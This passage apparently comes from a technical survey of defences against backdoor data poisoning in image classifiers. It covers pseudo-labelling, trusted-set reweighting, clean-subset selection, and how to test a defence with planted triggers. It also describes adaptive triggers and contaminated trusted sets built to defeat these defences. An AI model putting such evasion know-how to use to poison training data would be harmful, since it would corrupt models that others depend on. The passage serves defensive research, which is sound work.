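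If no clean seed images are available for the dataset itself, seeds from another dataset may be enough. When 100 clean ImageNet images were used to prepare the network for CIFAR-10, the success rates of all four attacks stayed at or below 3.5%. *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, 2025) removes the need for clean seeds by combining the meaning of the images with statistics of their losses. It reports an average defence rating more than 20% above existing methods.

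Ordinary labelling errors could be a bigger problem for the meta-split than these results suggest. One epoch is usually too short for a model to memorise a random wrong label, so the loss on a mislabelled image stays high and barely falls. The meta-split would classify the image as a hard clean example and return it to the clean pool with its wrong label. In a dataset with 9% accidental errors, this could undo much of the cleaning from stage 2. The experiments used standard benchmarks without added errors, so they do not show how serious the effect is.

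### When pseudo-labels restore the backdoor

Removing a label leaves the trigger in the image, so what the network learns from that image depends on the pseudo-label. In the worked example on the order of learning, each triggered image adds 0.9 to the trigger's initial push if its label is the target class, and −0.1 otherwise. If 5% of the dataset contains the trigger and a fraction $m$ of those images get the target class as their pseudo-label, the push is

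$$0.05\,\big(0.9m - 0.1(1-m)\big) = 0.05\,(m-0.1).$$

This gives 0.045, the same as the original attack, when every pseudo-label is false, and −0.005 when every pseudo-label is correct, which means the images slightly weaken the backdoor. Deleting the images would give zero, so correct pseudo-labels are better than deletion, because they train the network to classify trucks with stickers as trucks.

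Sharpening makes errors worse once the network favors the attacker's label. Suppose a backdoored network gives a triggered truck 60% for "bird" and 40% for "truck". Squaring and rescaling these probabilities changes them to 69% and 31%. If the network then fits that pseudo-label exactly and the process repeats, "bird" rises to 84% and then 96%. If "bird" had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 4% after three rounds. Real training is less regular, but a small difference in the network at the start of semi-supervised training could determine whether the backdoor grows or disappears.

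*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this danger by training two networks. The Victim is meant to learn the trigger, and the Beneficiary is the classifier that the defender will use.

The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. Images on which its predictions have low entropy become the suspicious set. The Victim then trains only on that set, which strengthens its response to the trigger. The Beneficiary trains on the remaining images and, in the last stage, also on the suspicious images with its own pseudo-labels.

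If the Beneficiary has partly learned the backdoor, it will label triggered images as the target class. The Victim also predicts that class for these images, so the method uses the Victim's predictions to reduce the class's share of the pseudo-label. It does the same to the trusted labels in case the filter missed some poisoned images. For a clean image, the reduction should have little effect on the true class.

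The Beneficiary also trains on blended images. AttentionMix finds the region of an image that the network responds to most strongly and blends it with the same region of another image. If the region accounts for 80% of the response in the first image and 20% in the second, the blended region is 80% the first image, and the new label is 84% the first class and 16% the second. In a backdoored network, the region with the strongest response is likely to be the trigger, so blending weakens it.

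Mixing images provides little defence without the rest of the method. Gao and colleagues tested CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another, against six attacks. It stopped only the label-consistent attack, and the other five still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, assign pseudo-labels only after training a classifier on clean images. They observe that small adversarial changes to an image affect a backdoored network's predictions less if the image contains the trigger, and they use this to identify a few clean images. They then make the backdoored network unlearn those images while relearning the rest of the data. They treat an image as clean if the resulting network misclassifies it, and as poisoned otherwise.

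The defender trains a new classifier on the clean images, relabels the poisoned ones, and fine-tunes on the combined dataset. Pu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of almost 0.00% and a negligible loss of accuracy, in tests with eight attacks and four datasets. This order should be safer than relabelling throughout training, since the classifier has little chance to learn the trigger before the poisoned images are added back. But accidental labelling errors may cause the same trouble as in the meta-split. A network that has learned little except the trigger would probably misclassify a randomly mislabelled image, and the method would then accept the wrong label as clean.

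### Treating the true label as hidden

Each method so far decides whether an example's label is trustworthy. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, avoid that decision and treat every true label as unknown. Their method, VIBE, describes how the dataset could have got its labels. If $l$ is the true class and $\tilde{y}$ the label supplied, then

$$p(\tilde{y}\mid x)=\sum_{l} p(\tilde{y}\mid l,x)\;p(l\mid x).$$

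The first factor describes how labels become incorrect, much like a transition matrix that can also depend on the image. The second factor is the classifier the defender wants.

Training alternates between estimating the hidden labels from the current network and fitting the network to those estimates. If each image were treated independently, the estimate for class $l$ would be proportional to $p(\tilde{y}\mid l,x)\,p(l\mid x)$.

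Suppose the classifier gives a poisoned truck labelled "bird" a 90% probability of being a truck and a 2% probability of being a bird. Suppose the network also estimates that 5.6% of trucks are labelled "bird", as in a 5% attack, and that all birds are. Multiplying each class's probability by the share of that class labelled "bird" gives $0.056\times0.90 = 0.050$ for "truck" and $1\times0.02 = 0.020$ for "bird". Ignoring the other classes, the estimated probability that the true label is "truck" is 72%.

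If the classifier had already learned the trigger and assigned probabilities of 98% to "bird" and 1% to "truck", the same calculation would put nearly all the weight on "bird". VIBE therefore also starts by learning features without labels.

VIBE does not treat each image alone. It estimates all the hidden labels together and requires the total for each class to match an estimated class size $\pi_l$. With $N$ images, it looks for weights $Q_{il}$ that minimise

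$$-\sum_{i,l} Q_{il}\log\big[p(\tilde{y}_i\mid l,x_i)\,p(l\mid x_i)\big]-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(Q), \qquad \sum_l Q_{il}=\frac{1}{N},\quad \sum_i Q_{il}=\pi_l.$$

Here $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the weights, and $\lambda$ controls how decisive the pseudo-labels are. Rescaling the rows and columns in turn solves this optimal transport problem quickly. The class sizes should make poisoned images less likely to be assigned to the target class. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poison taken from other classes, about 20% of the dataset has the target label, but only about 10% truly belongs to that class. However, the network learns the class sizes, so they do not impose a fixed limit.

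The pseudo-labels matched the true labels for 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 95% of CIFAR-100 images. For clean-label attacks, VIBE has a separate filter that groups images by their features and removes the most distant group if it lies far enough from the others. The filter lowered the label-consistent attack's success rate from 14% to about 6%.

Sabolić and colleagues compared the main methods on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 1% for the two adaptive attacks, 2.5% for the label-consistent attack and 10% for all others. The table gives attack success rates.

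| Attack | No defence | Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense | Adaptively Splitting Dataset | The Victim and The Beneficiary | VIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Blend | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 98.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Frequency | 100% | 2.6% | 100% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive Patch | 80.9% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
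| Adaptive Blend | 64.9% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 91.5% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 92.2% | 1.2% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.5% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

Each of the three older methods fails badly against at least one attack, while VIBE never does, although it is not the best method in every row. VIBE's designers ran the comparison themselves, as is usual.

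In the all-to-all attack, each class has its own target class, so the trigger does not predict any single label. The Victim network probably learns this attack too slowly for low entropy to identify the poisoned images. Methods that start from label-free features handle the attack easily because they can detect a wrong label regardless of which class it names.

Adaptive Blend was more successful against two of the defences than against no defence, and the same was true of Adaptive Patch against Adaptively Splitting Dataset. Pseudo-labels may be the reason. Both attacks include cover images, whose correct labels weaken the backdoor. If a defence removes those labels and a partly backdoored network replaces them with the target class, the cover images strengthen the backdoor instead. However, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses no pseudo-labels, also raised Adaptive Blend's success rate, from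 64.9% to 81.9%, so pseudo-labels cannot be the whole explanation.

VIBE also has a simpler version, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It did worse against Blend (8.7%) and Adaptive Blend (36.7%), probably because a class-level error rate cannot represent the role of the trigger. But the defender can see its estimated error rates. In the all-to-all attack, these resembled the attacker's actual relabelling pattern, so they could help a person decide what to inspect.

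A dataset can also contain more than one attack. When CIFAR-10 contained both BadNets and the label-consistent attack, each attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense and at most 2.2% of the time against VIBE.

### Attacks through the unlabelled images

An attacker who knows that the defender will discard labels can try to make the images themselves misleading. If the trigger makes the network's features for a picture of a truck similar to those for birds, the network may assign the pseudo-label "bird" even after the original label is discarded.

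Gao and colleagues tested Adaptively Splitting Dataset against a trigger optimised to bring the poisoned images as close as possible to the average features of the target class, using a network that the attacker had trained in advance. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without a defence and 1.5% of the time against Adaptively Splitting Dataset. Huang and colleagues tested their method against a trigger that gathers the poisoned images into a separate cluster, and the attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time.

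Both groups suggest that the triggers failed because they transferred poorly from the attacker's network to the defender's. That protection would be weaker if the defender used a frozen public encoder, since the attacker could optimise the trigger on the same features. Huang and colleagues excluded an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning because it requires control over the training loss as well as the data.

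Gao and colleagues designed a third type of trigger to make the loss on poisoned and clean images fall at similar rates, and tested it with different limits on how much it could change each pixel. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense kept the attack success rate below 1% at limits of up to 16 levels out of 255, but at 32 levels the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. Adaptively Splitting Dataset kept the rate below 1.5% at every limit tested.

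Other attacks target the stage that learns features without labels. Sabolić and colleagues tested one of these, CTRL, and found that VIBE resisted it better than Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense did, both with ordinary feature learning and with MIMIC, a version meant to withstand poisoning. They also built a trigger against VIBE's feature-learning method, and it succeeded 0.6% of the time. A defender who expects such attacks can therefore replace the feature-learning stage with a more robust one and leave the rest of VIBE unchanged.

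Before relying on any of these methods, a practitioner can repeat the planted-trigger test and, after each epoch, count the planted images that lose their false label in the split and those that get it back as a pseudo-label. The first count shows whether the split works. If the second rises during training, the network is restoring the backdoor, and deleting the suspect images would be safer than relabeling them.

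## Reweighting examples with a small trusted set

Adaptively Splitting Dataset and Prototype-Guided Robust Learning both start from a few images the defender knows are clean. Noisy-label researchers use such a trusted set to decide, at every training step, how much weight to give each suspect example. An example gets more weight if learning from it would improve the network's predictions on the trusted set. This method does not assume that bad examples are slow to fit, so it could work against strong backdoors as well as weak ones.

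### Computing the weights

The standard method comes from Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and let $L^v(\theta)$ be the average loss on the trusted set. For each batch, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give each example an adjustable weight $\epsilon_i$ and take a virtual training step with learning rate $\alpha$:

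$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha\sum_i \epsilon_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

2. Find how the trusted loss after that step would change if $\epsilon_i$ rose slightly above zero. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L^v(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial\epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\,\nabla L^v(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

3. Keep the positive part of the dot product, $\tilde w_i = \max\big(\nabla L^v(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\,0\big)$, and divide by the batch total so that the weights add up to 1.
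4. Return to $\theta$ and take the real training step with these weights.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example lowers the loss on the trusted set, and the example gets a positive weight. If they point in opposite directions, its weight is zero. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because raising the loss on an example tends to make training unstable.

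In each layer of a simple network, the dot product is the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer times the similarity of their gradients there. A feature that is inactive on every trusted image therefore contributes nothing to the weight, and a trigger is usually inactive on all of them.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a logistic classifier has to tell birds from trucks, and "bird" is the target class. Each image has a content feature $c$, which is 1 for birds and −1 for trucks, and a trigger feature $s$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The probability of "bird" is

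$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1c+w_2s)}}.$$

The label $y$ is 1 for "bird" and 0 for "truck". Each example pushes the weights $(w_1, w_2)$ in the direction of its negative gradient, $(y-p)(c,s)$. Both weights start at zero, and $p=0.5$ for every image. Trusted birds and trusted trucks then both push in the direction $(0.5, 0)$, which is the trusted direction.

| Training image | Label | Update direction | Dot product with $(0.5, 0)$ | Weight |
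|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | Bird | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | Positive |
| Truck mislabelled by accident | Bird | (−0.5, 0) | −0.25 | Zero |
| Truck with trigger (dirty-label poison) | Bird | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | Zero |
| Bird with trigger (clean-label poison) | Bird | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | Positive |
| Truck with trigger (cover image) | Truck | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | Positive |

The method rejects dirty-label poison for the same reason that it rejects an accidental labeling error. This holds however many images contain the trigger, whereas a higher poisoning rate can defeat small-loss selection. Cover images keep their full weight in training and reduce the weight the model gives the trigger, so they would weaken the backdoor.

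The clean-label poison gets the same weight as a clean bird, and each poisoned image raises the model's weight on the trigger by 0.5. The trusted set contains no trigger, so it can only be used to judge an image's content. Adding more clean images to the set would not help, because the trigger component of the trusted direction would still be zero.

### Learning the weight from the loss alone

*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) replaces the separate dot products with a small second network, $V(\ell;\phi)$, which maps an example's loss to the example's weight. The defender adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to lower the trusted loss after a virtual step. According to *CMW-Net* (2022), such a network can reproduce many older weighting rules, so the defender does not have to decide in advance whether high or low losses are suspicious.

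Putting $V(\ell_i;\phi)$ in place of $\epsilon_i$ in the virtual step gives

$$\frac{\partial L^v}{\partial\phi} = -\alpha\sum_i \big(\nabla L^v\cdot\nabla\ell_i\big)\,\frac{\partial V(\ell_i;\phi)}{\partial\phi},$$

where the trusted gradient is taken after the virtual step. The sum shows that the weight at a given loss depends on whether the examples with about that loss agree with the trusted set on balance. Two examples with the same loss always get the same weight, even if one is clean and the other is poisoned.

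In the two-feature example, every image starts with a loss of 0.69, so Meta-Weight-Net cannot distinguish them. If the classifier learns the content first and reaches weights of $(4,0)$, clean images have a loss of 0.018 and dirty-label poison has a loss of 4.02. Meta-Weight-Net can then learn to give high-loss images low weights. But if the classifier has also learned the trigger and reached $(4,8)$, the poison's loss is 0.018 too. At a 5% poisoning rate, clean images would greatly outnumber poisoned ones at that loss, so Meta-Weight-Net would probably give them all a high weight.

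Ren and colleagues' method still gives the two images dot products of opposite sign, about 0.0003 and −0.0003. The method has an advantage against a strong backdoor, but the dot products are now very small.

### When the trusted loss approaches zero

The gradient on the trusted images shrinks as the network fits them. The table shows the example at increasing values of the content weight $w_1$, with the trigger's weight still at zero.

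| Content weight | Probability of the correct label | Dot product, clean image | Dot product, dirty-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | −0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0000001 | −0.0003 |

Real dot products also vary with the images in the batch and with features unrelated to the class. Suppose this adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The error is negligible at first, but by the last row, a poisoned image would get a positive weight about 37% of the time, and a clean image 50% of the time. Dividing by the batch total worsens the problem because it scales tiny, mostly random numbers up to full-sized weights. The poisoned image also has a very high loss, so whenever it gets a positive weight, its gradient is far larger than a clean image's.

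Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse this process for a close relative of the method. Each example keeps a weight between 0 and 1, which every training step moves up or down. The labels are 1 and −1, the loss is squared error, and the change in an example's weight is approximately proportional to

$$u_i\sum_j K(x_i,x^v_j)\,u^v_j,$$

where $u_i$ is the network's prediction minus the label and $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on two inputs. For very wide networks with small learning rates, they prove that training probably goes through three phases:

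1. In the early phase, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. This takes about $1/(m\beta\gamma)$ steps, where $m$ is the size of the trusted set, $\beta$ is the product of the two learning rates (for the classifier and for the weights), and $\gamma$ measures how distinct the classes are.
2. In the filtering phase, the mislabelled examples stay at 0 while the network fits the trusted set.
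3. In the post-filtering phase, the trusted errors are so small that approximation errors can outweigh them, and mislabelled examples may regain weight.

The main assumption is that $K$ is above $\gamma$ for any two inputs of the same true class and below $-\gamma$ for inputs of different classes. Zhang and colleagues also give weaker versions that subtract a constant or the average gradient first. A dirty-label poison can satisfy the assumption for comparisons with trusted images. In the two-feature example it does, because a triggered truck still resembles trusted trucks. A conspicuous trigger could violate the assumption by changing the network's response so much that the truck no longer resembles the trusted ones.

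The proof also assumes that $K$ stays almost fixed during training. Ordinary networks learn new features, and Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images end up forming their own cluster. If that happens before the poison's weight reaches zero, the guarantee no longer applies. Mislabelled examples still carry some weight in the early phase, so a strong backdoor might form then if the classifier learns much faster than the weights adjust.

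Clean-label poison can satisfy all of these assumptions. Its labels are correct, so it counts as clean under the theorem, which guarantees it full weight.

Zhang and colleagues propose Feature-Based Reweighting, which avoids the virtual step and needs less compute. It compares each training image's features with those of the trusted images and generally raises the image's weight if its label agrees with the best-matching class. In effect, this is a label audit repeated during training. Against a backdoor, features from a frozen public encoder would probably be safer than features from the network being trained, for the same reason as in an ordinary audit.

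### Evidence from ordinary noise

Direct tests of Ren and colleagues' method or Meta-Weight-Net against backdoors are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary label noise. In the label-noise test closest to a dirty-label attack, Ren and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-10's labels to a single class. With ten trusted images per class, their method reached 86.7% clean accuracy, compared with 59.5% for ordinary training and 69.5% for random example weights. But fine-tuning an early-stopped network on the same 100 images reached 85.2%.

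Under 40% symmetric noise, random weights reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the learned weights and 68.0% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore did not require finding the wrong labels. So high accuracy under symmetric noise is weak evidence that a reweighting method would find poisoned examples.

Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy also declines late in training, as the theory allows. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.6% accuracy at the best epoch and 77.8% at the last. A defender could stop training at the most accurate epoch, but clean accuracy would not show whether the model had already learned a backdoor.

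Prototype-Guided Robust Learning is probably the most similar method that has been tested, but it also relies on a label check and unlearning, so its success does not show how well gradient-based weights would work.

### What a contaminated trusted set does

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put a few bad examples into the trusted sets of five defences. They tested four of the defences against BadNets and the fifth against random label flips on 20% of the training set.

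| Defence and purpose | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds triggered images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD, detects backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, repairs trained models | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, repairs trained models | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% |
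| Meta-Weight-Net, trains on noisy labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% clean accuracy | 81.8% |

Meta-Weight-Net looks the most tolerant of errors in the trusted set, since it still beat ordinary training's 70.0% when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. However, its test had no trigger, and random label errors do not all push the network in the same direction.

The two-feature example suggests that triggered images would do more harm. When the model's weights are zero, dirty-label poison would have to make up more than a third of the trusted set before poisoned training images got a positive example weight. If the content weight has reached 4 and one of 100 trusted images is poisoned, the 99 clean ones each push the model's weights in the direction $(0.018, 0)$ and the poisoned one pushes them in the direction $(-0.98, 0.98)$, for an average of about $(0.008, 0.010)$. The dot product of this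 average with a training image's own direction is 0.0018 for a poisoned image and 0.00014 for a clean one, so the poisoned image gets about 12 times the example weight.

Some noisy-label research concludes instead that a trusted set need not be clean. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best classifier for noisy data is also the best for clean data if, within each true class, the correct label is more common than any other. Wang, Lu and colleagues draw their validation set from the noisy data and reach 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise.

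The proof describes label noise with a transition matrix, which leaves out the trigger. A 5% dirty-label attack appears to meet the proof's condition easily, because about 94% of trucks keep the label "truck". But the classifier that best fits the poisoned data gives triggered images the attacker's label, so a random sample of the suspect data, used as the trusted set, would favor a classifier with the backdoor.

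### How poison gets past inspection

People who check images by hand miss some poisoned examples, especially clean-label ones. Zeng and colleagues built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack. They hired 48 professional annotators, three for each set, to decide whether each image was clean and matched its label. The annotators missed 8.3% of the examples in which only the label was wrong, 10.8% of dirty-label poison and over 86% of clean-label poison. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

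These error rates matter even for a small trusted set. Suppose a defender draws images at random from a CIFAR-10 dataset with 5% dirty-label poison until one annotator has approved ten per class. A third of the images labelled with the target class are poisoned, so the chance of approving at least one poisoned image is about 44%. If a second annotator, making independent mistakes, also had to approve each image, the chance would fall to about 7%. For a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the target class, adding the second annotator would lower the chance only from 63% to 61%.

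Automatic filters did worse than people when the poison changed labels, and although most did better than people on clean-label poison, none was reliable across attacks. Zeng and colleagues had five filters each select 100 images from a target class in which a third of the images were poisoned by BadNets. The best filter selected about 24 poisoned images, and two selected more than the 33 expected from a random draw. With Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, one filter selected only poisoned images for the target class.

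### Selecting a clean subset with Meta-Sift

Meta-Sift is Zeng and colleagues' own method for extracting a trusted set from suspect data. It rests on the idea that a network trained only on clean examples should fit the poisoned ones badly. The aim is therefore to split the dataset so that training on one part gives the highest possible loss on the other. If $v_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far example $i$ belongs to the training part, the problem is

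$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\,\ell_i(\theta^*(v)), \qquad \theta^*(v)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

An exact solution would take far too long, so Meta-Sift approximates it:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. For one more epoch, alternate between virtual steps, updates to a small network that turns each loss into a weight, and real steps.
3. Repeat this from five random starting points.
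4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, have each of the five pairs of networks weight one altered copy of the dataset, and average the weights for each image.
5. Keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

Meta-Sift computes weights from losses, as Meta-Weight-Net does, but needs no trusted set. Its task is easier than a full defence, because it only has to select a few examples and can ignore any doubtful ones. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison in any of three runs against each of 12 attacks. The images it selected from datasets of traffic signs and faces, and from three small subsets of ImageNet, also contained no poison.

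With 5% BadNets poison, the random alterations let Meta-Sift select about 5,170 images before any poison got in, compared with only 280 without them. Cropping, flipping and blurring probably disrupt a small patch more than they disrupt the object in the picture, so they might help less against a trigger that survives them.

Meta-Sift also assumes that poison makes up less than half of each class, and it failed when the share reached 50%. Zeng and colleagues consider such a high share unlikely in practice because an attacker would have to alter most of the data. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but a dirty-label attack concentrates its poison in one class. With $C$ classes of equal size, a poisoning rate of $1/C$ makes half of the target class poison. For CIFAR-10 that is 10%, a common rate in the experiments on other defences, and for CIFAR-100 it is only 1%.

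Attackers who knew the method did not get poison into the selected 1,000 images, even when they altered it to get high weights. The Narcissus test is weak evidence that the defence works, since the alterations cut the attack's success rate without a defence from 100% to below 10%. The test with BadNets is more convincing because the altered poison still worked about 90% of the time when there was no defence.

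The selected images worked well as a trusted set. With them, I-BAU reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack on traffic signs from 97.4% to 10.7%. The rate was 12.6% with a known clean set and 96.6% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

### Keeping the poison that inspectors find

A defender who checks images by hand may find some that are definitely poisoned. Most defences throw these away, although they contain the information that a clean trusted set lacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, keep both kinds. They mark each verified example with $g_j=1$ if it is poisoned and $g_j=0$ if it is clean, and score a training image $x$ by

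$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,x_j)}},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the images' features and $\tau$ controls how much the nearest examples dominate.

This can separate the two birds that gradient-based weights could not. Suppose the defender uses the two features directly, sets $\tau=10$, and has verified one clean bird, one clean truck and one poisoned bird with the trigger. Another bird with the trigger then scores 0.95, and a clean bird scores 0.05.

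This works only if the trigger shows up in real features. Han and colleagues trained a feature network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on other datasets. They used seven clean-label attacks, four of which were backdoors. Against the other three, which each target a single test image and use no trigger, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and discarded under 2% of the training data. They report that no other defence they tested suppressed the backdoors without discarding too much data.

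### Choosing the trusted set and the training schedule

About ten images per class is a reasonable starting point for reweighting a ten-class dataset. In Ren and colleagues' test with 40% of the labels changed to one class, using 15 trusted images in total lowered accuracy by only about two points, and using more than 100 gave no further improvement. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000. A larger set takes the network longer to fit, which should keep the weights informative for longer, but it is also harder to keep free of poison.

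The trusted images should cover every class evenly. Han and colleagues found that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. The images should also resemble the data the classifier will be used on, because the method gives more weight to training examples that lower the loss on the trusted images.

Where the trusted images come from matters more than how they are inspected. Photographs the defender took, or a copy of the data from before outsiders could alter it, are much safer than images picked by eye from the suspect dataset. Two people should still check the labels independently. If no outside source exists, Meta-Sift is a better choice than a random sample, provided that poison is unlikely to make up half of any class. The defender should keep some trusted images out of training, because a network's results on images that guided its training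 will look too good.

Ren and colleagues estimate that their reweighting method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 90 minutes on one graphics card, so reweighting would take about four and a half hours. Meta-Sift took just over eight minutes, though it needs a lot of memory.

A defender should also plot the trusted loss, because the weights mean little once that loss is close to zero. The defender could average each example's weight over the epochs before that point, discard the examples with the lowest averages, and train a new network on the rest. This procedure follows from the theory, but the experiments above do not test it. In a trial with a planted trigger, the average weight of the planted images should stay near zero throughout those epochs. If it rises towards the average for clean images,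 the defender should stop averaging at an earlier epoch or use another method.

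## Testing whether the defence worked

The defender has to train the final classifier and then attack it to find out whether it has a backdoor. The planted-trigger checks suggested so far cannot show this, because each examines only one step of a defence, such as which images a filter keeps, and a few dozen missed poisoned images may be enough to plant a backdoor. Detection scores cannot show it either, because an audit with a better score can leave a worse model.

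### The test procedure

1. Fix every setting of the defence, including the discard rate, before measuring any attack.
2. Make a copy of the dataset and plant a known trigger in some of its images. Keep the version without the planted trigger as a control.
3. Run the defence on both versions. If it filters or relabels the data, train a new network from random weights on the result, because the network that did the filtering has already learned from the poison.
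4. Train an undefended network on each version, with the same design and training schedule.
5. Measure clean accuracy, overall and for each class, on trusted images that played no part in training. Measure attack success on triggered copies of images from outside the target class.
6. Repeat with new random seeds, changing both the starting weights and the choice of poisoned images.
7. Repeat with other poisoning rates, triggers, target classes and numbers of attackers.

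Each setting needs four models: one trained on poisoned data without the defence, one trained on poisoned data with it, and two controls trained the same two ways on clean data. The attack must work on the undefended poisoned model, or a low attack success rate after the defence is not evidence that the defence worked. The controls show how often the trigger produces the target class through ordinary misclassification, and how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no poisoned data.

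The poisoning rates should include zero, a low rate such as 0.3%, and a high rate such as 5%, because some defences fail against weak backdoors and others against strong ones. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran defences on unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense lowered clean accuracy from 62.2% to 51.8%, while HARVEY lowered it only to 60.9%. On CIFAR-10, the same two defences lowered it by 2.3 and 0.8 points, so testing only on the easier dataset would have hidden most of the difference.

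Repeating the test matters because many defences either work or fail completely in a given run. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested CBD, which trains a classifier to be independent of a deliberately backdoored one. Against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, its average attack success rate over five runs was 14.7%, with a standard deviation of 32.9 points. Those figures are consistent with four runs near zero and one at about 74%. A defender who trained only once would probably have seen an attack success rate near zero. Even five good runs are limited evidence, since a defence that fails in 45% of runs would still pass five in a row about 5% of the time.

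### What a planted trigger can show

A real defender cannot measure the success rate of the attacker's trigger, but can plant a trigger of their own and test the defence on that instead. If the defence fails to remove the planted trigger, similar poison would also survive. If the defence removes it in every run, it would probably also remove similar triggers at similar poisoning rates.

Success against the planted trigger is much weaker evidence that the defence works against other kinds of trigger, and it doesn't show whether the original data contain one. The control is the dataset as the defender received it, without the planted images. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of those images, but both may contain the same real backdoor.

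Planting can also change how the defence treats the rest of the data. Many filters discard a fixed share of the examples, so they may discard conspicuous planted images in place of real poison. The planted trigger may also help the network learn a real one. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found that a single-pixel trigger in one corner of traffic-sign images worked only 1.0% of the time on its own, but 93.1% of the time when they added several other attacks, including a larger patch in the same corner. They suggest that the patch taught the network to look at that corner. A defender should therefore plant several dissimilar triggers, and train the model that will be deployed without any of them.

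### Reading the cost against a control

Published comparisons usually give the accuracy of a poisoned model before and after the defence, and treat the difference as the price of removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show how this can mislead. The tare is the weight of an empty container, which one subtracts from the reading on a scale. Here it is the accuracy that a never-poisoned model loses to the same defence. If $A$ is clean accuracy before the defence and $A'$ is clean accuracy after it, then

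$$\text{reported cost} = A_{\text{poisoned}} - A'_{\text{poisoned}}, \qquad \text{tare} = A_{\text{control}} - A'_{\text{control}}.$$

They measured both on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of attacks and defences. Most of the defences they tested repair a model after training, but the same comparison works for a training method. The accuracies below are calculated from their averages over eleven seeds, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets. Fine-tuning means further training on clean images, and SAU is a repair method based on adversarial examples.

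| Model | Before the defence | After fine-tuning | After SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65% | 90.64% | 90.26% |
| Never poisoned | 93.71% | 93.58% | 91.01% |

In the second row, SAU lowers accuracy by 2.70 points and fine-tuning by only 0.13. The gap is much smaller in the first row, which shows the poisoned model, where SAU lowers accuracy by 1.39 points and fine-tuning by 1.01. SAU leaves both models at about 91% wherever they started, so the poisoned model loses less only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. A practitioner who read only the first row would miss how much more accuracy SAU can remove than fine-tuning.

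The difference matters to anyone who is unsure whether an attack has taken place. If the data are poisoned with probability $q$, the expected loss of accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{tare} + q\times\text{reported cost}.$$

For $q=0.1$, this is 0.22 points for fine-tuning and 2.57 points for SAU. Anti-Backdoor Learning did far worse than either. Its reported loss in the same test was about 9 points, but its controls lost 33 points on average.

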